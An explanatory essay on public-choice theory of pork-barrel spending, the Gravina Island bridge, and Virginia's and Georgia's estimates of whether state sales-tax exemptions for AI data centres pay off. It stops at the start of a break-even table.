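# Tax breaks and siting subsidies for AI data centres, compared with the Bridge to Nowhere

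## What pork-barrel politics is, and how data centres are subsidised

American federal, state and county governments give tax relief, and sometimes land or power on favourable terms, to companies that build data centres. These are buildings full of computers, and the largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. One county gets the building, while taxpayers or electricity customers across a much wider area may pay part of the cost. This looks like pork-barrel politics, though how closely it fits depends on what makes a project pork and who pays for each kind of subsidy.

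### Pork, earmarks and logrolling

In pork-barrel spending, legislators direct money from taxpayers everywhere to a project in one member's district. Roads, harbours and dams are typical examples. The term was common in Congress by the 1870s, usually as an insult. Pork often takes the form of an earmark, a line in a spending bill that assigns a stated sum to a named project or place. The most famous modern earmark was for the Gravina Island bridge in Alaska, which opponents named the Bridge to Nowhere.

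A legislator who wants a harbour needs votes from members who have no use for it. The usual way to get them is logrolling, in which legislators vote for each other's local projects. An essay in the journal American Affairs defends the practice, arguing that nearly every district gained from earmarks in the long run, and party leaders have often used local projects to win votes for broad laws that might otherwise have failed. So a project can be pork and still be worth building, though the theory is about why legislatures build too many such projects.

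### Why the few beat the many

The people who pay for a local project far outnumber those who gain from it, yet they don't vote it down. The standard explanation, which the economist Mancur Olson first published in 1965 and set out again in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), is that people with a common interest do not automatically act on it, because each of them enjoys the result whether or not they helped to bring it about. Olson's example is a farmer whose crop would fetch a higher price behind a tariff. It makes no sense for the farmer to pay dues to a lobby, because one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, and if it does, the farmer will get the higher price anyway.

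How much this matters depends on the size of the group. If ten identical members share a benefit, each collects a tenth of whatever one of them wins by lobbying, but if a million share it, each collects a millionth, so nobody bothers to lobby. Two large firms that would both profit from a tax loophole each gain enough to lobby alone, and each has reason to bargain with the other. Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributes. For example, a union can make membership a condition of employment. Most taxpayers have no such incentive and belong to no organisation that acts for them.

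This pattern, in which a few people each gain a lot and many people each lose a little, is called concentrated benefit and diffuse cost. Business subsidies fit it well. *Spending to win*, a study of subsidies and political institutions, describes them as benefits that typically go to small groups. A data-centre subsidy has two such groups, the company that keeps the tax relief and the county that gets the building, and their interests can differ. Local voters may not be the main winners from a data centre, as they are from a bridge.

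### The model of Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, turned the idea into a model of a legislature. In its simplest form, n districts share all taxes equally, and one of them wants a local project of size x. The project brings that district a benefit b(x), which rises with size but by less and less, and it costs the treasury c(x). Write b′(x) and c′(x) for the extra benefit and the extra cost of making the project slightly larger. For the country as a whole, the project should grow until the two are equal:

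b′(x) = c′(x)

The host district pays only 1/n of the bill, however, so its representative wants the project to grow until

b′(x) = c′(x)/n

The right-hand side is now much smaller, and because b′(x) falls as the project grows, the district chooses a larger project. With more districts, each one pays a smaller share of the bill and the excess grows. Political scientists call this the law of 1/n.

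In a hypothetical example, ten districts equally share the cost of a road that runs through one of them and costs $10 million a mile. A road of x miles is worth 22x − 1.5x² million dollars to that district, so an extra mile is worth 22 − 3x million. The efficient length is four miles, where an extra mile is worth the $10 million it costs (22 − 3x = 10). But the district's own taxes rise by only $1 million a mile, so its representative asks for seven miles, where 22 − 3x = 1.

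| | Four miles | Seven miles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the host district | $64m | $80.5m |
| Total cost | $40m | $70m |
| Each district's share of the cost | $4m | $7m |
| Host's net gain if only its road goes ahead | $60m | $73.5m |
| Net gain per district if all ten build | $24m | $10.5m |

The last three miles are worth $16.5 million and cost $30 million. The host district still wants them because the other nine districts pay $27 million of that cost.

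On its own, the road would lose the vote nine to one. *Equilibrium Impotence* (Wallis and Weingast, 2005), a study of why Congress paid for so few canals and railways before the Civil War, focuses on this problem. A large project with local benefits makes most districts worse off, so a majority opposes it. Legislators get round this by bundling projects into one bill. Six of the ten districts could pass a bill for their own seven-mile roads, and each would gain $38.5 million while the other four each lost $42 million. But no district knows in advance whether it will be among the six. With a six in ten chance, it can expect to gain $6.3 million on average, whereas a bill with a road for every district would give it $10.5 million for certain. Legislators therefore tend to provide "something for everyone", which political scientists call universalism. All ten districts would do better still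 with four-mile roads, but no representative gains by shortening only their own.

The original model contains a further distortion. As Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"*, restated it, the cost of a project has three parts: spending inside the district, c₁, spending outside it, c₂, and side effects that no budget pays for, c₃. The representative maximises

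b(x) + c₁(x) − [c₁(x) + c₂(x)]/n − c₃(x)

The local spending c₁ has a plus sign because a district's politicians count wages paid to local builders as a gain, even though they are a cost to the treasury. This gives the politicians a reason to favour a larger project, apart from any benefit to people who use the road.

Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, tested whether members of Congress respond to these incentives. In 1998 the House rejected, by 337 votes to 79, an amendment to strip 1,653 transport projects worth $9.5 billion from a highway bill. Districts whose members voted to keep the projects received $21.0 million on average and bore $17.9 million of the tax cost. Districts whose members voted to strip them received $5.7 million and bore $18.8 million. For the projects he could match to a district, Knight estimated an efficient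 spending level of $5.0 billion, compared with actual spending of $7.5 billion. Districts with a seat on the transport committee received nearly three times as much as other districts. The effect of local spending on votes was robust in all his specifications. The effect of tax costs was weaker and in several of them statistically insignificant, roughly as one would expect if members notice a local project more readily than their district's small share of a national cost.

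The broader prediction, that legislatures with more seats spend more, has weaker support. Chen and Malhotra (2007), in *The Law of k/n*, reviewed earlier tests and found that it held for city councils and other single-chamber bodies, and for state senates, but not for state lower houses. Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, pooled thirty studies and found no robust evidence for it. This matters little for the comparison with data centres, which relies only on the incentive facing a single district that pays a small part of the bill. Knight tested that incentive directly.

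### Four tests

Four questions follow from the theory. A project that earns a yes to all of them is pork in the full sense.

1. Do the gains stay in the host district? A trunk highway also serves people who live elsewhere, and that gives them a reason to help pay for it. With a data centre, gains can leave in other ways, to the company's shareholders or to the makers of its equipment.
2. Do outsiders pay without noticing? There has to be a large group outside the district that bears the cost, and each member's loss has to be too small or too well hidden to act on. A county that gives up only its own tax revenue has no such group to draw on.
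3. Do legislators trade support for it? Members may swap votes for named projects. A tax law open to any company that qualifies, wherever in the state it builds, can pass without such a swap.
4. Would the project fail if its beneficiaries had to pay for it? If the people who gain would willingly cover the whole cost, the subsidy may be unfair or unnecessary, but the project itself is not waste.

Under benefit taxation, each district pays in proportion to what it gains. A district that gains nothing pays nothing and has no reason to object, so any project worth more than its cost can pass. In Wallis and Weingast's history, states came close to this by taxing land whose value a new canal would raise. Between 1790 and 1860, state and local governments spent over $450 million on transport, while the federal government, which the Constitution barred from taxing in this way, spent about $60 million.

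Making beneficiaries pay can also shrink a project without stopping it. In the invented example, beneficiaries who had to pay the full price would still build the road, but it would be four miles long instead of seven. DelRossi and Inman (1999) looked for this effect in federal water projects after a change in the share that localities had to pay. Knight reports that they found a 1 per cent rise in the local price reduced the size of the projects legislators requested by between 0.81 and 2.55 per cent.

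### What an AI training cluster is

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model handles its training data well. An AI training cluster does this with many thousands of specialised chips, connected by links fast enough for them to work on one model together for weeks or months. Similar chips then run the finished model for its users. Frontier compute is the capacity that companies use to train and run the most advanced models. Some of it is in hyperscale data centres, which a cloud or AI company builds for its own work, and some is in colocation data centres, which a landlord rents out to tenants.

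Most of the money spent on a data centre goes on equipment. Jared Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers*, written for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours broad and neutral taxes, models a $1 billion centre with $775 million of equipment, mostly servers, and a $225 million building. Large AI projects easily exceed $5 billion. Companies replace ordinary cloud servers every five or six years, but often replace AI servers after three, so a tax on equipment applies again with each replacement.

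### The kinds of siting subsidy, and who pays for them

A siting subsidy is any public benefit a company receives for building in a particular place. Who pays for it depends on the type of subsidy.

| Kind | What the company receives | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax exemption | Freedom from sales and use tax on servers and other equipment | State taxpayers, and local ones where the exemption covers local sales tax |
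| Property-tax abatement | Relief from part of the local property tax for a set number of years | The host county, city or school district |
| Land and infrastructure | Cheap sites, roads, water and sewer lines | The government that supplies them, usually local or state |
| Power terms | Low rates, or plants and lines whose cost others share | The utility's other customers, its ratepayers |
| Federal tax and land measures | Faster tax deductions, sites on federal land | Taxpayers nationwide |

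The sales-tax exemption is the most common tax break. At the average American rate of 7.52 per cent, Walczak put the tax on the $1 billion centre in his comparison at $58.3 million in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year. In a state of five million people, the first-year sum is less than $12 a head. This illustrates Olson's argument, because the company has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist, while a resident has hardly enough to write a letter. Of the twelve locations Walczak compared, only Santa Clara in California would charge the tax. He considers an exemption for business equipment sound tax policy in any industry, so it is disputed whether the exemption is a subsidy.

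Thirty-eight states offered tax incentives to data centres in April 2026, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Mackie (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research group critical of the tax breaks, counted forty in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), using a broader definition. The number is changing, because Maine repealed all its data-centre subsidies during the 2026 sessions and governors in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' subsidies.

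An exemption is also hard to see because the state forgoes tax revenue instead of appropriating money each year. Wallis and Weingast used the term "taxless finance" for an older, related practice, in which a government backs a project without raising current taxes, for instance by granting land to a railway. By CBPP's count, at least 14 states do not disclose what their data-centre subsidies cost. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against corporate subsidies, says in *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies* that some exemptions last as long as 40 years.

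Property-tax abatements are easier to trace, because the government that gives up the money usually also hosts the building. Walczak cites a Nebraska programme that can remove the tax on equipment for up to 15 years, and development authorities in Georgia that regularly abate it for up to ten. If the county also collects the remaining tax and gets the jobs, largely the same people gain and bear the costs, so the theory of pork applies less.

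Good Jobs First argues that large companies also negotiate low electricity rates directly with utilities, and that other customers make up part of the difference. Households then pay higher bills that don't list the data centre subsidy as a separate charge. Some states offer exemptions from regulation instead of money. Fortune (2025) described a West Virginia law that creates "microgrid" districts, where data centres can buy power from stand-alone plants outside local zoning and electric-rate regulation.

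A permanent federal rule now lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. They deduct the same total amount, but sooner. This may affect how much companies build, but because the rule applies in every state, it doesn't by itself give them a reason to prefer Ohio to Oregon. Providing federal land is closer to the traditional idea of pork because the land is in a particular place.

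### The but-for share

Whether a subsidy changes anything depends on the but-for share, which is the share of subsidised investment that would not have come to the place without the subsidy. If ten data centres of equal size claim an exemption and three would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the but-for share is 30 per cent, and the state has given up tax on seven that would have come anyway.

The cost of each dollar of investment that the subsidy really attracts is

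forgone revenue ÷ (but-for share × subsidised investment)

The but-for share is the share of investment that would not have come without the tax break. On Walczak's first-year figure, a state gives up about 6 cents for each dollar of investment the break attracts if that share is 100 per cent, and 58 cents if it is 10 per cent.

Nobody can observe the share directly, because that would require knowing where companies would have built under a different law. Many people with opinions about it also have a stake in the answer. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data-centre business of the property firm JLL, told Fortune that a site without incentives is "often a nonstarter", at least for hyperscale companies. Good Jobs First argues that incentives are wasteful when they pay a company for what it would do anyway.

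Both can be right, because the but-for share depends on the size of the place. A county may lose a project to a neighbouring county because of a modest tax bill, so its abatement has a high but-for share. The state would have had the project either way, so it gains nothing from the same abatement. Walczak writes that the only question about the coming wave of data centres is where they go. If he is right, the but-for share for the United States as a whole is close to zero. A state that repeals its exemption alone may still lose projects to its neighbours, even if a repeal by every state at once would drive very few out of the country.

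## The Gravina Island bridge in Alaska, 2005 to 2015

Ketchikan is a town of about 14,000 people in south-east Alaska. Its airport is across a narrow sea channel on Gravina Island, where about 50 people live. A ferry crosses the channel in seven minutes and leaves every 30 minutes in winter and every 15 minutes at busy times in summer. In 2005 Congress set aside $223 million of the estimated $398 million cost of a bridge to replace the ferry.

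The project history kept by Alaska DOT&PF, the state's transport department, traces the plan to a 1998 transport act. In September 2004 the Federal Highway Administration chose a route with two bridges that would cross the channel by way of Pennock, a smaller island in the middle. The crossing would have been nearly as long as the Golden Gate Bridge, and taller than the Brooklyn Bridge so that cruise ships could pass underneath.

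### The local case for a bridge

Ketchikan wanted the bridge to reach its airport and open up land, though opponents described it as a bridge for 50 people. In the Senate debate of 20 October 2005, printed in the Congressional Record (2005), Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska senator and a native of Ketchikan, described a town six blocks deep and sixteen miles long, with steep ground behind it and a national monument beyond. In a letter, the local Chamber of Commerce counted 20,195 acres of private, borough and state land that a bridge would open up. The town needed new industry because its pulp mill, historically the largest employer, had closed. School enrolment had fallen by 20 per cent.

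At extreme tides, the ferry could not carry vehicles, including fire engines and ambulances. The chamber put the airport's traffic at 130,000 passengers a year, while airport figures for 2006 show more than 200,000 passengers and 350,000 ferry riders. The airport employed 180 people, and a sawmill on the island employed another 50 to 100. The chamber said that voters had backed the bridge by two to one in a referendum and that the town had been waiting for it since the airport opened in 1973.

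The benefits look smaller in the state's forecasts. Alaska DOT&PF's *Gravina Access Project Final SEIS* (2017), an environmental study, predicted 336 developed acres on the island by 2033 with a bridge at the airport, compared with 16 acres by 2030 if nothing changed. That would matter to a small town, but it is under 2 per cent of the land the chamber counted. This bridge would have cost $305 million to build, or about $950,000 per extra acre if developing land had been its only purpose.

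Airport travellers would have gained less from the bridge than they might have expected, because the route was long. Alaska DOT&PF's *Gravina Access Project Record of Decision* (2017) describes a later version of the two-bridge route, which started a mile and a half south of downtown and ran almost six miles from there to the terminal. The ferry leaves from less than three miles north of downtown.

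### Cost per resident

Tom Coburn, the Oklahoma Republican who led the Senate attack on the bridge, divided the $223 million earmark by the island's 50 residents and got $4.46 million each. He said the money would buy each of them a Learjet. For the full $398 million, the cost per person varies widely depending on which group is counted.

| Group | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Gravina Island | 50 | $7.96 million |
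| Residents of the Ketchikan area | 14,000 | $28,400 |
| Airport passengers in a year | 200,000 | $1,990 |
| Ferry passengers in a year | 350,000 | $1,140 |

The cost per person is 280 times higher for the island than for the town. Coburn's use of the island's population was misleading, since nearly everyone who would have used the bridge lived elsewhere. But dividing the cost among the town's residents still gives almost $114,000 for a family of four, for a crossing that already had a ferry. Even if 350,000 people a year had used the bridge for 75 years, construction alone would have cost about $15 a crossing, before interest or upkeep. In 2021 the ferry charged an adult $6 for a same-day return.

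Whether the bridge was worth building depends on how much better it would have been than the ferry, which no choice of denominator can show. Neither side in the Senate offered a figure for that improvement.

### How the bridge got into the 2005 act

Don Young, Alaska's only member of the House of Representatives, chaired its transport committee. The Congressional Record (2005) for July shows that he called up the final version of the 2005 transport bill on the House floor. The bill provided $286.4 billion for roads and public transport, which the Republican Study Committee (2005), a group of conservative House members, said was about 35 per cent more than the previous act. The Associated Press reported that the bill passed the House by 412 votes to 8 and the Senate by 91 to 4.

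Earmarks in the act were called "high priority projects", a term that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Safe, Accountable, Flexible, Efficient Transportation Equity Act* (2005). One table of them had at least 4,651 numbered entries, and the usual count for the whole act is more than 6,000. With projects in so many places, few members had a reason to vote no, which is the "something for everyone" outcome that the theory of pork predicts. Alaska did especially well, receiving $223 million for the Gravina bridge and $229 million for a bridge across Knik Arm, an inlet beside Anchorage.

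How much an earmark costs other states depends on how it is counted. Some earmarks counted against the sum that a formula assigned to each state, so they only determined how the state spent money it would have received anyway. Others, known as "above the line", were added to that sum. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, found $6.9 billion of above-the-line earmarks in the act's main highway section and described them as effectively free money for states and their legislators. The $452 million for Alaska's two bridges included both kinds.

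### The Coburn amendment

Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans a few weeks after the act passed. On 20 October 2005 Coburn proposed to block both Alaskan bridges and move some of their money to the Interstate 10 bridge over Lake Pontchartrain, which the storm had badly damaged. He wanted to move all of it, but said the highway formula made that impossible. The final version of his proposal would have moved $125 million, all of it above-the-line money, and let Alaska keep the rest for other projects. If that was all the above-the-line money for the bridges, the other 72 per cent of their funding came out of Alaska's own allotment.

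The amendment failed by 82 votes to 15. The Washington Times (2005) counted eleven Republicans and four Democrats in favour. They included both senators from Louisiana, which would have received the money.

Ted Stevens, Alaska's senior senator and a former chairman of the Appropriations Committee, had threatened to resign if the Senate took money from Alaska alone. He warned his colleagues that "it could happen to you, too". Kit Bond of Missouri, who was managing the spending bill, thought the bridge would get in the way of floatplanes and cruise ships, and said it would not have been his priority. He still voted to protect it, arguing that senators from elsewhere shouldn't set Alaska's transport priorities.

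Two other votes that day help to explain this one, since they suggest that most senators were unwilling to cancel another state's project or delay their own. The Senate voted 86 to 13 to keep three much smaller earmarks, for an art museum's parking facility in Omaha, an animal shelter in Rhode Island and a sculpture park in Seattle. Stevens then offered an alternative that would have frozen the act's money for every bridge until the Louisiana bridge had funding. The Senate rejected it 61 to 33.

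None of this proves that senators explicitly traded votes. They could oppose Coburn's amendment for other reasons. It saved no federal money, and Bond expected emergency funds to pay for the Louisiana bridge anyway. Stevens and Murkowski also fairly complained that only Alaska would pay. Still, Stevens's warning makes clear that senators had reason to protect one another's projects, even a bridge that some of its defenders thought unwise.

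### Ridicule removed the label and left the money

Congress, still embarrassed by the "Bridge to Nowhere", removed the earmarks for both bridges from the final spending bill on 16 November 2005. Alaska could now choose how to spend the money but received the same amount as before, so taxpayers in other states saved nothing. When a government elsewhere announces the end of an unpopular subsidy, it is worth checking how much the recipient still gets.

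While the earmark stood, Alaska could spend the money on the bridge or lose it. Removing the earmark was important because any money the state spent on the bridge then left less for other roads.

### Alaska would not fill the gap

Sarah Palin supported the bridge when she ran for governor in 2006. She wanted the state to build soon, "while our congressional delegation is in a strong position to assist". In January 2007, a month after taking office, she withdrew the state's $185 million share from the budget. On 21 September she cancelled the bridge. She said the project was still $329 million short and Congress had little interest in paying more. The shortfall implies that the state was counting on only $69 million, less than a third of the original earmark. Alaska DOT&PF's history attributes her decision to rapidly rising costs, which is consistent with her explanation.

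Alaska could have found the $329 million still needed for the bridge, but it chose to do without the bridge instead. In the autumn of 2005 the state was due to pay every resident a dividend of $845.76 from its oil-wealth fund, about $510 million in all. The bridge's supporters had campaigned for some thirty years on the understanding that Washington would pay most of the bill.

This is good evidence about Alaska but weaker evidence about Ketchikan. Most Alaskans live far from the town, so if the state had paid for the bridge, people elsewhere would still have been funding a local project, though on a smaller scale. To close the gap itself, Ketchikan would have needed about $23,500 from each resident. A useful test in other cases is whether the people who wanted a project paid for it themselves when outside money ran short.

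### The road to a missing bridge

The state did build one part of the plan, the Gravina Island Highway, a 3.2-mile gravel road finished in 2008. It cost more than $25 million and runs from the airport's access road to a dead end where the bridge would have landed. A television reporter who flew over the road in September 2008 saw nobody on it.

The 2005 act had a separate line for "earthwork and roadway construction" on the Gravina project. State officials said they went ahead with this work because the money was federal and they would otherwise have had to return it. A spokeswoman for Palin, by then running for vice-president, said the governor had no choice because the earmark allowed no other use and the state had signed the contract before she took office.

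That defence was too strong. A spokesman for the state's transport department said Palin could have cancelled the contract and reimbursed the builder. She had done this with an $18.6 million road contract in Juneau, at a cost of $65,500. A Federal Highway Administration spokesman said Alaska could have declined the money, which would have let Congress use it elsewhere. But Alaska would have gained nothing by returning the money, and the road, though nearly useless, was free to the state.

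The road has some value because it gives the public access to land on the island, and the state later counted it towards the project's development goal. But nobody would have chosen this route if they hadn't expected a bridge at the end of it. Any subsidy that a recipient must spend on one purpose or give back creates the same temptation to finish part of a project after the reason for it has gone.

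### The state chooses ferries

Federal funding for the project survived a challenge in the House in 2011, while Alaska was still comparing alternatives. On 22 October 2015 the state recommended keeping the existing ferry and improving its terminals, and the Federal Highway Administration agreed in June 2017. The Record of Decision compared the options as follows.

| Option | Cost to build | Life-cycle cost |
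|---|---|---|
| One bridge at the airport | $305m | $322m |
| Two bridges by way of Pennock Island | $354m | $385m |
| Two additional ferries (three versions) | $91m to $122m | $294m to $338m |
| Better terminals for the existing ferry | $46m | $171m |

In 2005 the Chamber of Commerce argued that a bridge would be cheaper in the long run than an inadequate ferry service. This was partly right, because a bridge at the airport would have cost about as much over its life as buying and running two more ferries. But the state's traffic studies found no need for more ferries within 75 years, so the fair comparison was with the ferry Ketchikan already had.

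Both bridge designs also had safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration judged the airport bridge a hazard to aircraft. The Coast Guard said the Pennock route would not meet the reasonable needs of shipping, and cruise lines worried about steering large ships under either bridge. Their objection was serious because the town had received about 800,000 cruise passengers in the summer of 2005. The borough's mayor endorsed the ferry plan.

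### Gravina against the four tests

Most of the gains would have gone to travellers, landowners and builders in the Ketchikan area. Some would have spread further, because the airport handles cargo for south-east Alaska and the town's hospital serves the surrounding islands, but the ferry already provided most of these wider benefits.

Outsiders would have paid a good part of the bridge's cost, and at first few of them noticed. The $223 million earmark came to about 75 cents for each American and was one of thousands of projects in the act. Stevens argued that the money came from highway users, not taxpayers, but the drivers who paid fuel tax were also spread across the country. Much of the earmark, however, appears to have come from Alaska's own allotment. To that extent, the people paying without noticing were other Alaskans, who would have had less money for their own roads.

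There is strong evidence that legislators supported one another's projects. The bridge passed as part of a bill that included something for nearly every district, and senators with no stake in the bridge defended it when Coburn singled it out.

The bridge also failed when its beneficiaries would have had to pay more of the cost. Tolls could not have saved it. The state estimated that a toll would have lowered the airport bridge's total life cost only from $490 million to $427 million, and that a $5 toll would have reduced development on the island by about 13 per cent. The state then settled on a $46 million project, much as the districts in the theory choose a shorter road when they have to pay the full price.

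Gravina therefore counts as pork on all four tests, with some doubt about how much of the bill belonged to outsiders.

### What became of earmarks

The bridge made earmarks notorious, but the Senate kept defending them for several years. In 2007 it voted 82 to 14 against Coburn's proposal to freeze earmarked road spending until the country had repaired its deficient bridges, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Bridges won't get earmark money*. In 2009 it voted 70 to 27 to set aside another of his amendments, against "wasteful and parochial pork projects", according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 105*.

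Congress stopped earmarking in 2011, after Republicans won control of the House. The ban rested on party rules and the decisions of committee leaders, so Congress could end it without passing a law. In 2021 the appropriations committees brought earmarks back as "community project funding" in the House and "congressionally directed spending" in the Senate. Members must now publish their requests and certify that they have no financial interest in them. The new rules also bar earmarks for for-profit companies, so a company that wants public money for a data centre has to get it another way.

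## Virginia and Georgia: two official estimates of what a sales-tax exemption buys

For many companies, that other way is a state sales-tax exemption. Virginia's saved data-centre companies $1.94 billion in the year to June 2025. Whether the public lost that money depends on how many of the data centres would have come anyway, and official estimates differ widely. Virginia assumes that 90 per cent of the investment came because of the exemption. Researchers working for Georgia's state auditor estimated the share in Georgia at 30 per cent. On Virginia's own revenue figures, the exemption is a bargain if the share is 90 per cent but loses money if it is 30 per cent.

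### How Virginia's exemption works

*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), the Georgia study, traces Virginia's exemption to the state's loss of an Apple data centre to North Carolina. In 2009, when Apple was leaning towards Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple went there instead. Virginia responded with its own exemption, hoping to win the next project.

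Data-centre operators and their tenants in Virginia pay no sales tax on servers, routers, the software that makes them work, cooling equipment or backup generators, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The exemption applies again each time they replace this equipment, but it doesn't cover the building itself.

An operator first has to sign an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), the state agency that recruits businesses, and commit to a minimum investment and number of jobs, usually $150 million and 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The thresholds are lower in poorer areas. A landlord and its tenants can meet the thresholds together, so colocation centres can qualify as well as hyperscale ones.

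The exemption expires in 2035 for most companies. Under a 2023 amendment, a company that invests $35 billion in the state and creates 1,000 jobs keeps it until 2040, and one that invests $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs keeps it until 2050. The ordinary threshold amounts to one job for every $3 million invested, and the highest to one for every $40 million. The expiry date already affects decisions because companies typically compare the costs of sites over 15 to 20 years, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which audits state programmes for Virginia's legislature.

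Companies reported the following totals to VEDP, which did not check them.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that used the exemption | 48 | 56 |
| Total investment | $32.0bn | $48.6bn |
| Exempt equipment and software | $21.7bn | $33.2bn |
| Tax saved | $1.29bn | $1.94bn |
| New jobs | 1,197 | 1,610 |

In fiscal 2025 the companies saved $1.2 million in tax for each new job. This ratio is a poor way to judge the exemption, because data centres employ few people once they open and benefit a government mainly through the taxes they pay.

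The exemption's cost has grown far beyond what legislators expected. When they renewed it in 2016, the forecast for fiscal 2021 was $56.6 million, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group that criticises the exemption. Companies saved 34 times that amount in fiscal 2025. The institute also cites a JLARC finding that five companies received 82 per cent of the benefit. By Olson's reasoning, so few companies should be able to organise easily to defend the exemption.

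### The state gives up the tax and counties collect the revenue

VEDP estimates that the investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $5.35 billion in tax revenue over five years, the usual life of the equipment, compared with $3.23 billion in sales tax forgone. Most of the revenue goes to local governments.

| | State | Local | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue over five years | $1.72bn | $3.63bn | $5.35bn |
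| Sales tax forgone (split estimated) | $2.36bn | $0.88bn | $3.23bn |

Virginia does not publish the split in the second row. The state's share is roughly its 4.3 per cent state sales-tax rate applied to $54.8 billion of exempt purchases, and the rest of the forgone tax would have gone to local and regional funds. On these figures, the state expects to collect 73 cents for each dollar it forgoes, while local governments expect to collect more than four dollars.

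This is because state and local governments tax different things. The state relies largely on income and sales taxes from workers, and data centres employ few people. Counties and cities tax the buildings and the equipment inside them, which are worth billions.

Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the most visible gains. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reported that the county expected $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres this year, or about $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. Statewide, the exemption cost about $220 per resident in fiscal 2025, before counting any revenue in return. Counties without data centres share the state's loss but collect none of the property tax.

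Revenue gains are uneven even among established markets. In five localities with relatively mature data-centre industries, JLARC found that the industry supplied between less than 1 per cent and 31 per cent of local revenue. Some localities had cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centres. Economically distressed areas could use the revenue, but many of them, especially in the south-west, lack the power supply and large flat sites that companies want.

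This is much like pork-barrel spending, in which one area benefits and taxpayers across a wider area pay, except that here the taxpayers are the state's rather than the nation's. But the comparison assumes that the state lost sales tax it would otherwise have collected. If a data centre would have gone to Ohio without the exemption, Virginia would not have collected sales tax on its servers anyway.

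### Where the 90 per cent came from

JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) judged Virginia's exemption "relatively effective" and estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using it would not have come to the state otherwise. The Virginia Department of Taxation still uses this figure, though it notes that a more recent JLARC analysis put the share as high as 100 per cent. The department does not derive either number, and the only reason it quotes for the exemption's influence is that competition between states had increased over the previous decade.

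Some other evidence supports a high figure. Most states that compete with Virginia have similar exemptions. Data-centre companies also told the auditors in 2024 that the exemption was important in deciding where to build, and their representatives all said that letting it expire would hurt the state. But companies that save hundreds of millions of dollars have an obvious reason to say this.

The estimate is also old. Between fiscal 2010 and 2017, Virginia spent $559 million on a group of 11 incentives that included the data-centre exemption. Companies now save more than three times that in a single year from the data-centre exemption alone. Northern Virginia has since gained more builders, suppliers and customers, which give companies reasons other than tax to stay.

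Georgia's researchers once used the same but-for share, 90 per cent. They took it from Virginia's 2019 report for their 2022 study because Georgia's exemption, passed in 2018, was too new to have a useful record. They thought it fitted what industry representatives had told them, that an incentive might not "seal the deal" but the lack of one could "kill the deal". The 2022 study therefore gives no independent support to Virginia's estimate.

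### How Georgia got to 30 per cent

By 2025 Justice and Shepherd had better data. Georgia's revenue department gave them information on 34 data centres that had used the exemption or applied for it, and Aterio, a property-data company, supplied a list of data centres across the country. They used both to estimate a fixed-effects regression, a statistical model that compares each place with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about the place that doesn't change, such as its geography.

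The model also accounted for changing conditions, including electricity prices, local wages in data processing, the supply of workers and competing exemptions in neighbouring states. The researchers measured data-centre activity by employment, which they estimated from each building's floor area. They concluded that the exemption explained 30 per cent of the activity in Georgia and that the other 70 per cent would probably have happened anyway.

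This approach has an advantage over asking companies because it uses what they built. But the study includes no regression table or margin of error for its 30 per cent estimate, so a reader can't tell whether 15 or 50 per cent would fit the data nearly as well. Floor area is also a rough measure of investment, since a building full of AI chips costs far more than an ordinary one of the same size. And states don't adopt exemptions at random. If a state passes one just as its market is about to grow for other reasons, the model may credit the exemption with some of that growth. If a state passes one because it is falling behind, the model may understate the exemption's effect.

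Other evidence that Justice and Shepherd reviewed suggests that tax has a modest influence on where companies build data centres. Companies first rule out sites with a high risk of natural disasters, then look for good infrastructure and above all cheap, available electricity. They usually consider subsidies only once they have a shortlist. But if two shortlisted sites are almost equally good, a 6 per cent saving on billions of dollars of equipment could easily determine which one a company chooses.

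Virginia's auditors thought that competition between states made the exemption more influential, while Georgia's model allowed for exemptions becoming less effective as more states offer them. Both effects are possible. What matters to Virginia is the share of data-centre investment it would lose if it alone repealed its exemption, and neither study measured that directly for the current AI boom.

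That share may differ by type of data centre. JLARC's 2024 report noted that some AI work, such as training, can be done in rural areas far from customers. A training cluster therefore has more possible sites than a cloud data centre that needs to be near the others in Loudoun, and is probably easier for another state to attract. This is a reason to expect a higher but-for share for frontier compute than for the industry as a whole, though not necessarily 90 per cent.

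### The exemption breaks even at about 38 per cent

Virginia's figures are enough to calculate how high the but-for share has to be, although the state does not do so itself. Let b be the but-for share, R the $5.35 billion of expected revenue, and T the $3.23 billion of forgone sales tax.

With the exemption, state and local governments collect R. Without it, a share b of the investment goes elsewhere. The rest still comes and pays sales tax as well as its other taxes, so governments collect (1 − b) × (R + T). The gain from having the exemption is the difference:

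gain = b × R − (1 − b) × T

The exemption breaks even when the revenue from the data centres it attracted equals the sales tax forgone on those that would have come anyway. This happens when b = T/(R + T), which is about 38 per cent. The same formula, used with the estimated split of the forgone tax, shows whether each level of government gains or loses.

| But-for share | State | Local governments | Total |
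|---|---|---|---|
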